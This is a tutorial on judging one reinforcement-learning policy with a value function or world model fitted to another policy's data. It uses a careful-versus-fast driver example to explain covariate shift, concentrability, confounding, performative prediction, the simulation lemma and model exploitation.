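# Judging one policy with a value function or world model trained on another policy's data

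## What does it mean to judge one policy with data from another?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each choice affects both the immediate reward and the situation that follows. Its methods produce rules for acting, called policies, such as a rule for dosing a drug, steering a car, or picking the next advertisement. People who need to judge a new policy often have only records of an old one. For example, a hospital may have years of notes on how its doctors treated patients and want to know how those patients would have fared under a different rule.

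The usual approach is to fit a model to the old policy's data and use it to assess the new policy. The model may be a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, or a world model, which predicts what will happen next after a given action. Either can fit the data closely and still be badly wrong about the new policy, because the new policy may lead to situations that are rare in that data.

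### A car, a road and a ditch

A car is in one of three *states*: at the centre of the road, at its edge, or in the ditch beside it. At each step the driver picks one of two *actions*, driving carefully or driving fast, and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
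|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Careful | 1 | Centre 0.99, edge 0.01 |
| Centre | Fast | 1.2 | Centre 0.7, edge 0.3 |
| Edge | Either | 1 | Centre 0.5, ditch 0.5 |
| Ditch | Either | 0 | Ditch, for good |

At the centre, driving fast gives a slightly higher reward than driving slowly but makes the car slide to the edge thirty times as often. At the edge, whichever action it takes, the car recovers half the time and otherwise goes into the ditch and stays there.

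A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with stated probabilities. The only two policies that matter here are always driving carefully and always driving fast. Engineers tend to call a policy a "controller". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, explains that control theory calls the decision-maker the controller and its environment the plant, and uses costs in place of rewards. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, or *rollout*, which is a sequence of a state, an action, a reward, the next state, and so on.

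What happens to the car next doesn't depend on how it reached the edge. This is the Markov property, and a decision problem that has it is a Markov decision process. Real systems seldom show their full state. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, a robot gets a camera image of a door, which could come from many places in a building, and each place may call for a different action. Most research on learning from fixed records treats the observation as if it were the state, and *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) acknowledges doing the same.

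### What a policy is worth

To compare the two drivers one has to add up the rewards along a trajectory. The standard way is to give later rewards less weight, by multiplying each by a *discount* $\gamma$ once for every step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The sum $G$ is the *return*. With this road's discount of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. One can also read the discount as a chance of $1-\gamma$, here one in ten, that the drive ends at the next step. A car that stayed at the centre forever would have a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ if it earned 1 per step, and 12 if it earned 1.2. These are the maximum returns for the careful and the fast driver respectively, but neither driver reaches them because their cars slide.

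The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ if policy $\pi$ makes every choice from there on. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, whether or not $\pi$ would have chosen it, and following $\pi$ afterwards. Both values depend on $\pi$, so the same spot on the road has one value for the careful driver and another for the fast one.

Nobody needs to simulate endless trips to find these numbers. The return from now on is the present reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step on, so the value of a state must equal the expected reward there plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the state that comes next:

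$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows. This equation is called the *Bellman equation*. There is one for each state, and together they determine the values.

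On the road they are short. The ditch is worth 0. At the edge both drivers earn 1 and then have an even chance of getting back, so for either of them

$$V(\text{edge}) = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times V(\text{centre}) = 1 + 0.45\,V(\text{centre}).$$

For the careful driver the equation at the centre is

$$V(\text{centre}) = 1 + 0.9\,[\,0.99\,V(\text{centre}) + 0.01\,V(\text{edge})\,].$$

Putting the expression for the edge into it gives $V(\text{centre}) = 1.009 + 0.89505\,V(\text{centre})$, and so $V(\text{centre}) = 1.009/0.10495 \approx 9.61$. For the fast driver it is

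$$V(\text{centre}) = 1.2 + 0.9\,[\,0.7\,V(\text{centre}) + 0.3\,V(\text{edge})\,],$$

which becomes $V(\text{centre}) = 1.47 + 0.7515\,V(\text{centre})$, and so $V(\text{centre}) = 1.47/0.2485 \approx 5.92$.

Starting from the centre, always driving carefully is worth 9.61 and always driving fast is worth 5.92. The extra 0.2 per step from driving fast is far too little to make up for ending up in the ditch sooner. The gap is even larger without discounting, because the careful driver stays on the road for 202 steps on average and the fast driver for fewer than nine.

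The action values show why the superscript matters. A single fast step at the centre, with careful driving ever after, is worth

$$Q^{\text{careful}}(\text{centre}, \text{fast}) = 1.2 + 0.9\,(0.7 \times 9.61 + 0.3 \times 5.33) \approx 8.70,$$

where 5.33 is what the edge is worth to the careful driver. Someone who took 8.70 for the worth of the fast driver would be almost three points too high, and there is no learning error anywhere in that number. It is the exact answer to a different question, namely what one lapse costs a driver who is otherwise careful.

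### Two ways to learn a value from records

So far we have assumed that the table of probabilities is known, but in practice we have only records of past trips. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides methods for estimating values from such records by whether they first estimate a model. A model-free method estimates the value of the centre directly, by averaging the discounted returns that followed each visit to it. A model-based method first counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and estimates the reward that followed. It then either solves the Bellman equation with the estimated probabilities and rewards, or runs a policy inside the model and averages the returns of the simulated trips. The learned predictor is called the *world model*, or dynamics model.

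The world model looks like the better tool for judging a new policy. The chance of sliding after a fast step depends on the road, not the driver, so a correct model of the road works for any driver. Averaging the careful driver's returns estimates only $V^{\text{careful}}$, and estimating $V^{\text{fast}}$ from the same records requires additional methods. But the world model is also learned only from the states and actions in the records, and its predictions elsewhere are guesses.

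With three states, all this would fit in a table, and a combination that never came up would leave an empty cell. Camera images and patient histories vary too much for a table, so practitioners fit a neural network, which interpolates between the cases in its training data and returns a number for any input. This makes the network useful, but it also means that the output doesn't show which combinations were missing from the data.

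### Scoring, choosing and vetoing

People use such estimates for several purposes, some of which allow for more error than others. The simplest is to score a finished policy. The estimate is then the final result (5.92 for the fast driver), so any error in it directly affects our judgment of the policy.

Choosing between two policies tolerates more error, because only their order matters. If the careful driver's score is right, the fast driver's could be 3.6 points too high and the choice would still be correct. With thousands of candidates, smaller errors can change the choice, since the policy with the highest score may well be the one whose score is most overestimated. Offline reinforcement learning, which Prudencio and colleagues survey, is the extreme case. The algorithm searches over every policy that its network can represent, and must find one better than the policy that produced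 the data, using a fixed dataset and no further access to the world. Older algorithms that reuse past experience often fail in this setting, because their designers relied on new experience to correct mistaken estimates.

A running system can also use the estimate to veto single actions. Suppose the car has a filter that uses $Q^{\text{careful}}$ and blocks any action worth at least half a point less than the best one available. At the centre it blocks fast driving, which is worth 8.70 when the best action is worth 9.61. At the edge both actions are worth 5.33, so it allows both. The margin at the centre is 0.92, about a quarter of the gap between the two complete policies, so a much smaller error is enough to make the filter fail. The driver and the filter together also form a new policy. If the filter mistakenly allows fast steps, the car will be at the edge more often than it was with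 any careful driver.

### The driver in the records and the driver on trial

The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the data, and the *target policy* is the one someone wants to judge. When they are the same, evaluation is easy, because one can run the policy and average the returns. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) calls this on-policy evaluation and warns that running an untried policy can be costly, dangerous or unethical, for example in clinical trials and autonomous driving. The little road example has the same problem, since every trial of the fast driver ends in the ditch.

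*Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of the target policy from the behaviour policy's data, without running the target policy. The thesis *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which a log records situations, the actions taken in them and the outcomes. The behaviour policy, which may be unknown, chose the actions, and the task is to estimate what the average outcome would have been if the target policy had chosen them instead. This case is a contextual bandit, in which an action affects its own outcome but not which situation comes next. For example, showing one visitor to a news site a different headline usually doesn't change who visits next.

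Judging one policy with another's data is harder in driving and medicine. In *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018) trace the difficulty to two sources, using the example of a clinician who amputates a limb that the target policy would have left. First, nobody sees how that patient would have done without the operation, a problem that also arises with a bandit. Second, the amputation changes the patient's later condition, so every subsequent entry in the record describes a course of illness that the target policy would probably not have produced. Liu and colleagues point out that this second effect occurs only when decisions are made in sequence, and that most work on causal inference leaves it out.

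Both are present in the road example. Suppose that all the data come from five trips by the careful driver, which is about 1,010 steps before the last trip ends in the ditch. None of those steps is fast, so the data show neither the reward of 1.2 nor the 0.3 chance of sliding. Only about ten of the steps, or one in a hundred, were at the edge, where the fast driver would spend 23 of every 100 steps on the road. A policy's *state-visitation distribution* is how often it is in each state. When rewards are discounted, this distribution usually gives less weight to later visits too, but the contrast hardly changes. The edge then takes up 0.9 percent of the careful driver's time on the road and 21 percent of the fast driver's. *Coverage* is the extent to which the data include the states and actions that the target policy will meet, and here it is poor for the fast driver in both states and actions.

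A few runs on a test track with no ditch might show how much reward fast driving earns and how often it makes the car slide. But any estimate of what happens after a slide would still depend on the ten recorded steps at the edge. Those steps are such a small share of the records that a model could be quite wrong about what happens there and still fit the careful driver's trips almost perfectly.

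## Is this mismatch the same thing as covariate shift?

This mismatch is partly the same as covariate shift. In statistics, *covariate shift* means that a model's inputs (the covariates) have a different distribution in training than in use, while the relation from input to output stays the same. Shimodaira (2000) gives sample surveys as an example in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. A survey might reach too many retired people, but if they answer as retired people elsewhere would, only the mix of ages is wrong.

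A world model of the road fits this description well, because both drivers share one table of probabilities and differ only in how often they use each row. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) points out that standard off-policy evaluation methods also assume that the same law governs the next state in the data and in use. This assumption would fail if, say, the tyres wore out after the data was collected.

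### When the shift does harm

Covariate shift needn't do lasting harm. Suppose a model has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and one setting $\theta^*$ gives the right probability of every output $y$ for every input $x$. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of slides, shows why $\theta^*$ is the best choice whatever the mix of inputs. For any single input,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(Y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta}(Y \mid x)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) \ge 0 .$$

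The left side is how much better, on average, $\theta^*$ predicts the output than some other setting does. The right side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is never negative. Since $\theta^*$ does at least as well at every input, it also does so in any average over inputs. But other settings may tie with it. If no record includes the edge, a model that is right about the centre and wrong about the edge fits the records as well as $\theta^*$ does.

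A model that is too simple loses this protection. Suppose someone estimates the chance that a car on the road will be in the ditch at the next step, using a single number for both centre and edge. The careful driver's records give about 1 in 202, because about one step in a hundred is at the edge and half of those end in the ditch. The right number for the fast driver is 1 in 8.7, and a million more trips by the careful driver would not bring the estimate closer to it. A model with separate numbers for the two positions would get zero for the centre and one half for the edge from either driver's records.

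Shimodaira proved a general version of this. If the model is too simple, then with very large samples it is best to weight each record by its input's frequency in the target population divided by that input's frequency in the data. With moderate samples, the best weights for such a model lie between these and equal weights. If the model is correct, equal weights are best.

Even a correct model needs enough records. Each of the five careful trips ends with a fall into the ditch, so the data contain exactly five falls, but the number of visits to the edge varies by chance. It averages ten and could easily be seven or thirteen. The estimated chance of falling on each visit would be 5/7 with seven visits and 5/13 with thirteen. If the model is right about everything else, including what happens when someone drives fast at the centre, the careful driver's estimated value lies between 9.46 and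 9.70, and the fast driver's between 4.89 and 6.67. The fast driver's range is about seven times as wide because he goes to the edge more often. Large neural networks are seldom too simple in the way the single number was, so too little data is probably the bigger problem for them.

### Density ratios and coverage

How far apart are the two drivers? Islam, Teru and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift*, define the discounted share of time that a policy spends in a state as

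$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\big[\,p_0(s) + \gamma\,p_1(s) + \gamma^2\,p_2(s) + \cdots\big],$$

where $p_t(s)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ after $t$ steps. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. If one reads the discount as a one-in-ten chance that the drive ends at each step, $d^\pi(s)$ is the probability that the car is in state $s$ when the drive ends.

For the careful driver, starting at the centre, the shares satisfy

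$$d(\text{edge}) = 0.9 \times 0.01 \times d(\text{centre}), \qquad d(\text{centre}) = 0.1 + 0.9\,[\,0.99\,d(\text{centre}) + 0.5\,d(\text{edge})\,].$$

The fast driver's equations have 0.3 and 0.7 in place of 0.01 and 0.99. Solving both pairs gives:

| State | Careful driver | Fast driver | Fast ÷ careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 95.3% | 40.2% | 0.42 |
| Edge | 0.9% | 10.9% | 12.7 |
| Ditch | 3.9% | 48.9% | 12.7 |

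The fast driver's share at the edge is lower than the 21 percent given earlier because these shares also include time in the ditch. The last column is the *density ratio*, the target policy's share divided by the behaviour policy's. Swapping the two policies changes how large this ratio gets. If the fast driver had produced the records and the careful driver were being judged, the largest ratio would be only 2.4, at the centre, because the fast driver visits all three states fairly often.

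Many algorithms correct for the new policy's different actions but not for its different states. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) lists several popular ones. In simulations of pole balancing and HIV treatment, the paper's own method, which corrects for both, found better policies than an established algorithm that corrects only for actions. Islam and colleagues trained policies for simulated control tasks on records at least a set number of episodes old, and the results got worse as the records got older. They attribute this to the shift in states, but older records also come from policies that chose different actions, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

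The theory of offline learning usually takes the ratio over pairs of state and action and looks at its worst case, the *concentrability coefficient*:

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a}\,\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^b(s,a)},$$

where $d^b$ is the distribution of the data. It is always at least 1, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, and close to 1 if the data resemble what the target policy would produce. In that case, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it may be enough simply to imitate the policy in the records.

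For the fast driver and the careful driver's records, $C$ is infinite because the records contain no fast step at the centre, which makes the denominator zero. If the careful driver had driven fast on one centre step in a hundred, fast steps at the centre would make up 0.94 percent of the data and 40.2 percent of the fast driver's time, and $C$ would be about 43 (counting the two actions at the edge as one, since they have the same effect).

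The difference between 43 and infinity is the difference between a rare case and an absent one. More records of the same kind will eventually contain enough of anything rare. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, studied an algorithm that looks for the best policy in $N$ records of a problem with $S$ states. Unless the data come almost entirely from the best policy, it falls short of that policy by at most about

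$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C}{(1-\gamma)^5\,N}},$$

where $C$ is the coefficient of the best policy. Doubling $C$ therefore has the same effect on this bound as halving the number of records. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid a similar dependence on $C$. Earlier theory had required a bounded ratio for every possible policy, and so records of practically every action in every state. Here it is enough to cover the one policy that the algorithm is trying to match.

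*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy when the coefficient is infinite. This is a worst-case result, and a particular dataset may still show how to improve a little. But the values of unrecorded actions have to come from something other than the data. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues treat every unrecorded action as a step into a permanent state with no reward, so the fast driver would score 0 instead of 5.92.

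In practice nobody knows $C$ exactly. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it depends on the best policy, which the algorithm is still trying to find, and recommends approximations such as estimated density ratios. $C$ is still hard to determine when the target policy is named in advance. The ratio of 12.7 at the edge was calculated from the full table, including the 0.3 chance of sliding, which doesn't appear in the careful driver's records.

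### A value belongs to one policy

So far the output has been a single step. A value function outputs a whole return, and that return depends on the policy that drives afterwards. That is why the same fast step at the centre is worth 8.70 under one policy and 5.92 under the other. The relation from input to output differs between the two policies, so this isn't covariate shift.

More records of the careful driver can't close that gap, because the 8.70 has no error to correct. Density ratios don't help either, because they change how much each state counts in the fitting, and a value function that is exact in every state stays the same under any weights.

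The careful driver's value function can still give the right answer, but only when combined with the fast driver's state distribution. One fast step at the centre, followed by careful driving, lowers the expected return by 0.92 compared with driving carefully throughout. If the driver takes two fast steps before becoming careful, then three, and so on, each extra step lowers the expected return by another 0.92, multiplied by the discount and by the chance that the car is still at the centre, since a fast step at the edge loses nothing. The fast driver spends 40.2 percent of the discounted time at the centre, or 4.02 of a discounted total of ten steps, and $4.02 \times 0.92 \approx 3.70$ accounts for the whole gap between 9.61 and 5.92.

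Li and colleagues show that one can also work from single steps, using how often each combination of state, action and next state occurs under the behaviour policy to calculate the long-run average reward of any other policy. These frequencies determine the transition probabilities. The probability of a next state is the number of times it followed a given state and action, divided by the number of times that state and action occurred together. This can't be calculated for a state and action that never occurred together, because it would mean dividing by zero.

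### Hidden reasons for the recorded actions

Even single steps in the records can mislead if whoever chose the actions knew something that the records leave out. Bannon, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Causality and Batch Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a meditation app that lowers its users' stress and also advertises a multivitamin. The vitamin has no effect on stress, but people who take it are less stressed on average because more of them have the app. Vitamin use therefore predicts stress quite well as long as the population stays the same, even though giving everyone the vitamin would not change their stress. The app is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome. Judging a policy requires $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$, the distribution of outcomes if people were made to take an action, rather than $P(Y \mid X = x)$, the distribution among people who happened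 to take it.

The same thing can happen on the road. Suppose a random half of all steps are icy, and a fast step at the centre makes the car slide with probability 0.5 on ice and 0.1 on dry road. The average is 0.3, as in the table. Suppose also that the driver can see the ice and drives fast only when the road is dry, but the log doesn't record the ice. Fast steps at the centre then lead to a slide with probability 0.1 in the log, however much data it contains, and a model fitted to it would give always driving fast a value of 8.63 instead of 5.92. The error comes from the driver's choice of when to drive fast, not from a lack of fast steps in the log.

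If the log did record the ice, the relation would be the same for every driver again, but the log would contain no fast steps on ice, which is a second problem. The standard assumption in causal inference, *strong ignorability*, rules out both problems. It requires that, among cases with the same recorded features, the action chosen is independent of how the case would have turned out under either action, and that each action had some chance of being chosen. Bannon and colleagues say that this assumption often fails in practice. Choosing actions at random, as in a clinical trial, removes the confounding, but hospital records seldom come from trials.

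### When the judgement changes the outcome

Covariate shift takes the new distribution of inputs as given. When people act on a model's judgement, their actions help to produce that distribution. For example, if they approve the fast driver, the car will be at the edge more often. The road doesn't react to their decision, but households and firms do react to decisions that affect them, which can also change the relation between inputs and outputs.

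Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made this argument against the economic models of his time. Economists fitted equations to past data and then used them to simulate new government policies. But the equations summed up the decisions of people who had expectations about policy, and a new policy would change those expectations. In his example about inflation, output rises above its trend only if prices rise faster than people expected:

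$$\text{output} - \text{trend} = k\,(\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation}).$$

As long as average inflation is steady, expected inflation is constant, and higher inflation reliably goes with higher output in the data. A government that relied on this link and raised inflation permanently would gain no extra output once people expected the higher rate, because actual and expected inflation would have risen by the same amount.

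The error can be large. Lucas considered an investment tax credit that lasts a year on average and is then unavailable for five. Firms make purchases earlier to get the credit, and he calculated that its effect would be about 4.5 times as large as economists would predict if they assumed firms expected it to be permanent. He thought the figure would be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust.

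Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts, but he argued that this gave no evidence about how well they could compare policies. The fitted equations depended on the old policy, much as the careful driver's value function depends on careful driving. He thought economists could still predict the effects of a new policy by estimating how behaviour varies with the policy rule, provided the rule was fixed and everyone understood it. Keynesian economists later questioned how much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s his argument explained.

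*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought a similar idea into machine learning. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper defines $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ as the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters $\theta$, and judges each model by its average error on its own $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. In its credit simulation, applicants change features such as their number of credit lines to look safer, but their chance of default stays the same, so a given number of credit lines now corresponds to a different risk than before.

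The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data. This can make its predictions match the outcomes without minimizing its error, as an example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. In one version, a model predicts that a coin will land heads with probability $0.5 + \theta$, and the true probability is $0.7 + 0.2\,\theta$, so a higher prediction makes heads more likely. If the model first predicts 0.5, the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. After retraining, the model predicts 0.7, and the true probability rises to 0.74. Further retraining raises it to 0.748 and then towards 0.75, where the prediction equals the true probability. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at that point *performatively stable*. Yet a model that predicted 0.833 would have a lower average squared error, even though the true probability would be only 0.767, because the coin would be more predictable.

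Retraining is guaranteed to settle only under certain conditions, one of which is that the data respond weakly enough to the model. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms does reach a stable point. But a stable model isn't necessarily a good one, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which the methods that look for stable points settle on the model with the largest error.

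## How does a small error in a world model become a large error about a policy?

Suppose an engineer fits a world model of the road and gets only one number wrong. In the model, a car at the edge gets back to the centre with probability 0.95, but the true probability is 0.5. A network could make this error because the careful driver spends few steps at the edge, so those steps hardly affect the fit.

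One can measure the error at a state by how much probability the model puts on the wrong next state (the *total variation distance*). This is 0.45 at the edge and zero everywhere else. The careful driver spends 0.9 percent of the discounted time at the edge and the fast driver 10.9 percent, so the average one-step error is about 0.004 on the careful driver's states and 0.049 on the fast driver's. Both look small. But solving the Bellman equation with 0.95 in place of 0.5 gives these values:

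| Policy | True value | Value in the model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 9.61 | 9.96 | 0.35 |
| Always fast | 5.92 | 10.56 | 4.65 |

The model's estimates are nearly right for the driver who produced the records and badly wrong for the other. They also rank the two drivers in the wrong order, so anyone who relied on them would choose the fast driver and lose 3.70 points of real value.

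### The simulation lemma

The two errors in the table follow from a result called the *simulation lemma*. Write $P(s' \mid s)$ for the true probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under a given policy, $\hat P$ for the model's probability, and $V$ and $\hat V$ for the policy's true value and its value in the model. If the rewards are right, subtracting one Bellman equation from the other leaves

$$\hat V(s) - V(s) = \gamma\Big[\sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\,\hat V(s') - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V(s')\Big].$$

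Adding and subtracting $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,\hat V(s')$ splits this into two parts:

$$\hat V(s) - V(s) = \gamma\,\varepsilon(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\big[\hat V(s') - V(s')\big], \qquad \varepsilon(s) = \sum_{s'}\big[\hat P(s' \mid s) - P(s' \mid s)\big]\hat V(s').$$

The term $\varepsilon(s)$ is the effect of the wrong prediction at this one step. What remains is the same value error one step later, at a state to which the real road leads. That error splits in the same way, and so does the next. Adding up all the steps from the starting state $s_0$ gives

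$$\hat V(s_0) - V(s_0) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\varepsilon(s).$$

So the error in a policy's value is a sum of one-step errors, each weighted by how often that policy visits the state. On the road only the edge contributes. The model moves 0.45 of probability from the ditch, which is worth 0, to the centre, so $\varepsilon(\text{edge}) = 0.45\,\hat V(\text{centre})$. With $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 9$, the errors are

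$$\text{careful: } 9 \times 0.0086 \times 0.45 \times 9.96 \approx 0.35, \qquad \text{fast: } 9 \times 0.1087 \times 0.45 \times 10.56 \approx 4.65.$$

Both lines use the same wrong number. The fast driver's error is 13 times as large almost entirely because he is at the edge 12.7 times as often.

*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification* (Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2023) uses this equation with the model and the real environment swapped, so that visits are counted inside the model and next states are given their true values. This version gives the same two errors. The fast driver is at the edge 19.4 percent of the time inside the model, because he keeps getting back to the centre and sliding again, but each false recovery now counts for 5.92 instead of 10.56.

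The engineer can't work out either form from the careful driver's records, because one requires the fast driver's real visits and the other requires true values. The engineer can make the model fit the records as closely as possible, but Liu and colleagues, who gave the amputation example, point out that this only minimizes a bound on the error about the *behaviour* policy.

Many textbooks state the lemma as a worst-case bound instead. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 on this road. One factor of 10 comes from the model possibly being wrong at every step, and the other from the effect each error can have on the predicted value of everything that follows. The largest one-step error here is 0.45 and no value exceeds 12, so the bound is $9 \times 0.45 \times 12 = 48.6$, which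 is too large to be useful. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the best possible bound of this kind. It grows more slowly than the model error and comes to 9.6 here, still twice the fast driver's actual error.

If we replace the largest error with the average error over the fast driver's own states, the bound becomes $9 \times 0.049 \times 12 \approx 5.3$, quite close to 4.65. But the engineer can estimate only the average over the careful driver's states, which gives 0.42. That is too low by a factor of 11 as a bound for the fast driver.

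Anyone who looked separately at the ten recorded steps at the edge would notice the error in this example, because they would see about five falls, while the model predicts a fall on only one step in twenty. That check is easy with three states, but with camera images nobody has a list of the states that a new policy will visit more often, so nobody knows which records to check.

### When a model starts from its own predictions

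The calculation so far solved the Bellman equation exactly. With large models, people usually run simulated trips (rollouts) instead, and this adds a difficulty. A test of prediction accuracy normally starts from a recorded state and checks the prediction one step ahead, but in a rollout, every prediction after the first starts from the model's previous output.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that if every one-step prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, then after $H$ steps the predicted distribution of states is off by at most $H\varepsilon$, and never by more than 1. With an error of one percent per step, up to half of the predicted probability could be on the wrong states after 50 steps.

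This assumes that the one-step error stays small at every state the rollout reaches, including states the model predicted. On the road, every predicted state is still one of the three real ones. But a model that predicts images may produce a blurred car or half a pedestrian. No record starts from such an image, so the next prediction is a guess, and later predictions build on that guess. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) attributes the problem to training these models to minimize one-step error even though policy search needs many steps.

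Researchers often limit the damage by keeping rollouts short, typically 15 to 20 steps from a recorded state. Another option is to train the model on its own outputs. Kieto (2026) did this in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* for a battle game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. During training, the model predicted up to 4,096 steps ahead from its own predictions. But on games played by a policy that was not in its training data, its errors about the health of heroes and towers after 200 steps were larger than those of a forecast in which nothing changes. The model received the real actions of all ten heroes throughout, so the drift came only from its own predictions.

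### A better fit can lead to a worse decision

A model with lower prediction error can still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a second model of the road is right about the edge but gives careful driving at the centre a 0.03 chance of sliding instead of 0.01. Its average error on the careful driver's states is 0.019, five times that of the first model, and it fits the records slightly worse by likelihood, the usual measure. Yet its estimated value is 8.94 for careful driving and 5.92 for fast driving, so an engineer using it would correctly choose careful driving.

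Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Models are trained to assign high probability to recorded next states, but users want them to lead to good actions. Lambert and colleagues compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models that assigned higher likelihood to an expert policy's trajectories tended to yield higher reward. They saw no clear trend when they measured likelihood on data from the whole state space.

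They also deliberately altered a good model to make the planner perform worse. With the original model of the cart, the planner earned a reward of 176. They adjusted only the network's last layer, about one percent of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that a planner can do badly with a model that fits the data well, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model. The comparison across many models is better evidence of how often that happens, but it covers only two simulated tasks.

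Lambert and colleagues partly remedied this by giving more weight to training data near the expert's trajectory, which improved the cart's performance when there was little data. But this method requires knowing good behaviour in advance, and performance fell when the data came from too narrow a band around the trajectory, because the planner sometimes left that band. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many remedies that others have proposed since.

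There may be no single best model for all policies. In an example from Dong and colleagues, each policy visits a different part of the state space, and each available model can be accurate in only one part. A model fitted to all the data gives poor value estimates for every policy, even though each policy has a model that would estimate its value well. Their algorithm therefore chooses the policy and the model together, and it lowers its estimates where there is little data.

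### Why the winning policy is usually overrated

An engineer who scores many policies and keeps the one with the highest score will also tend to overestimate that policy, even if the scores are unbiased. Suppose 100 policies are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 too high on average, because the scores differ only in their errors. With ten policies it would be about 1.5 too high, and with 10,000 about 3.9. Similar policies tend to have similar errors, so the effect would be smaller for 100 variants of one policy than for 100 unrelated policies.

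This happens with scores from the real system too. Kieto tested policies in sets of 60 real games, and one that looked best had won 45 percent. In 300 new games it won 34 percent. New games correct the score because the luck doesn't repeat. New rollouts inside a faulty world model average out the randomness in the simulation but not the model's error, so the faulty road model will still value the fast driver at 10.56 however many trips one simulates.

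Most algorithms change a policy little by little in whatever direction raises its score in the model, rather than picking one from a list. This leads them towards policies that the model overrates, a problem called *model exploitation*. *Mismatched No More* (2021) warns that a policy may learn to visit the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the old policy almost never enters one region. All rewards there are negative, but the model assigns a reward of 20 to part of it. The mistake hardly affects the training loss, but the best policy according to the model goes straight to that region.

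In the driving example, suppose each driver chooses at random between driving carefully and driving fast, with a fixed probability of driving fast. As that probability rises from 0 to 1, the driver's true value falls steadily from 9.61 to 5.92, but the value in the faulty model rises steadily from 9.96 to 10.56. The model therefore ranks every pair of these drivers in the wrong order, so a search that follows it lowers the true value at every step and ends with a policy of always driving fast.

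A model with smaller errors can still rank policies wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it reverses the true order of at least one pair of policies, and proves that this is nearly unavoidable when policies can vary continuously. If a small change to a policy raises its true value but lowers its value in the model, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. Such a change always exists unless the model ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies doesn't help.

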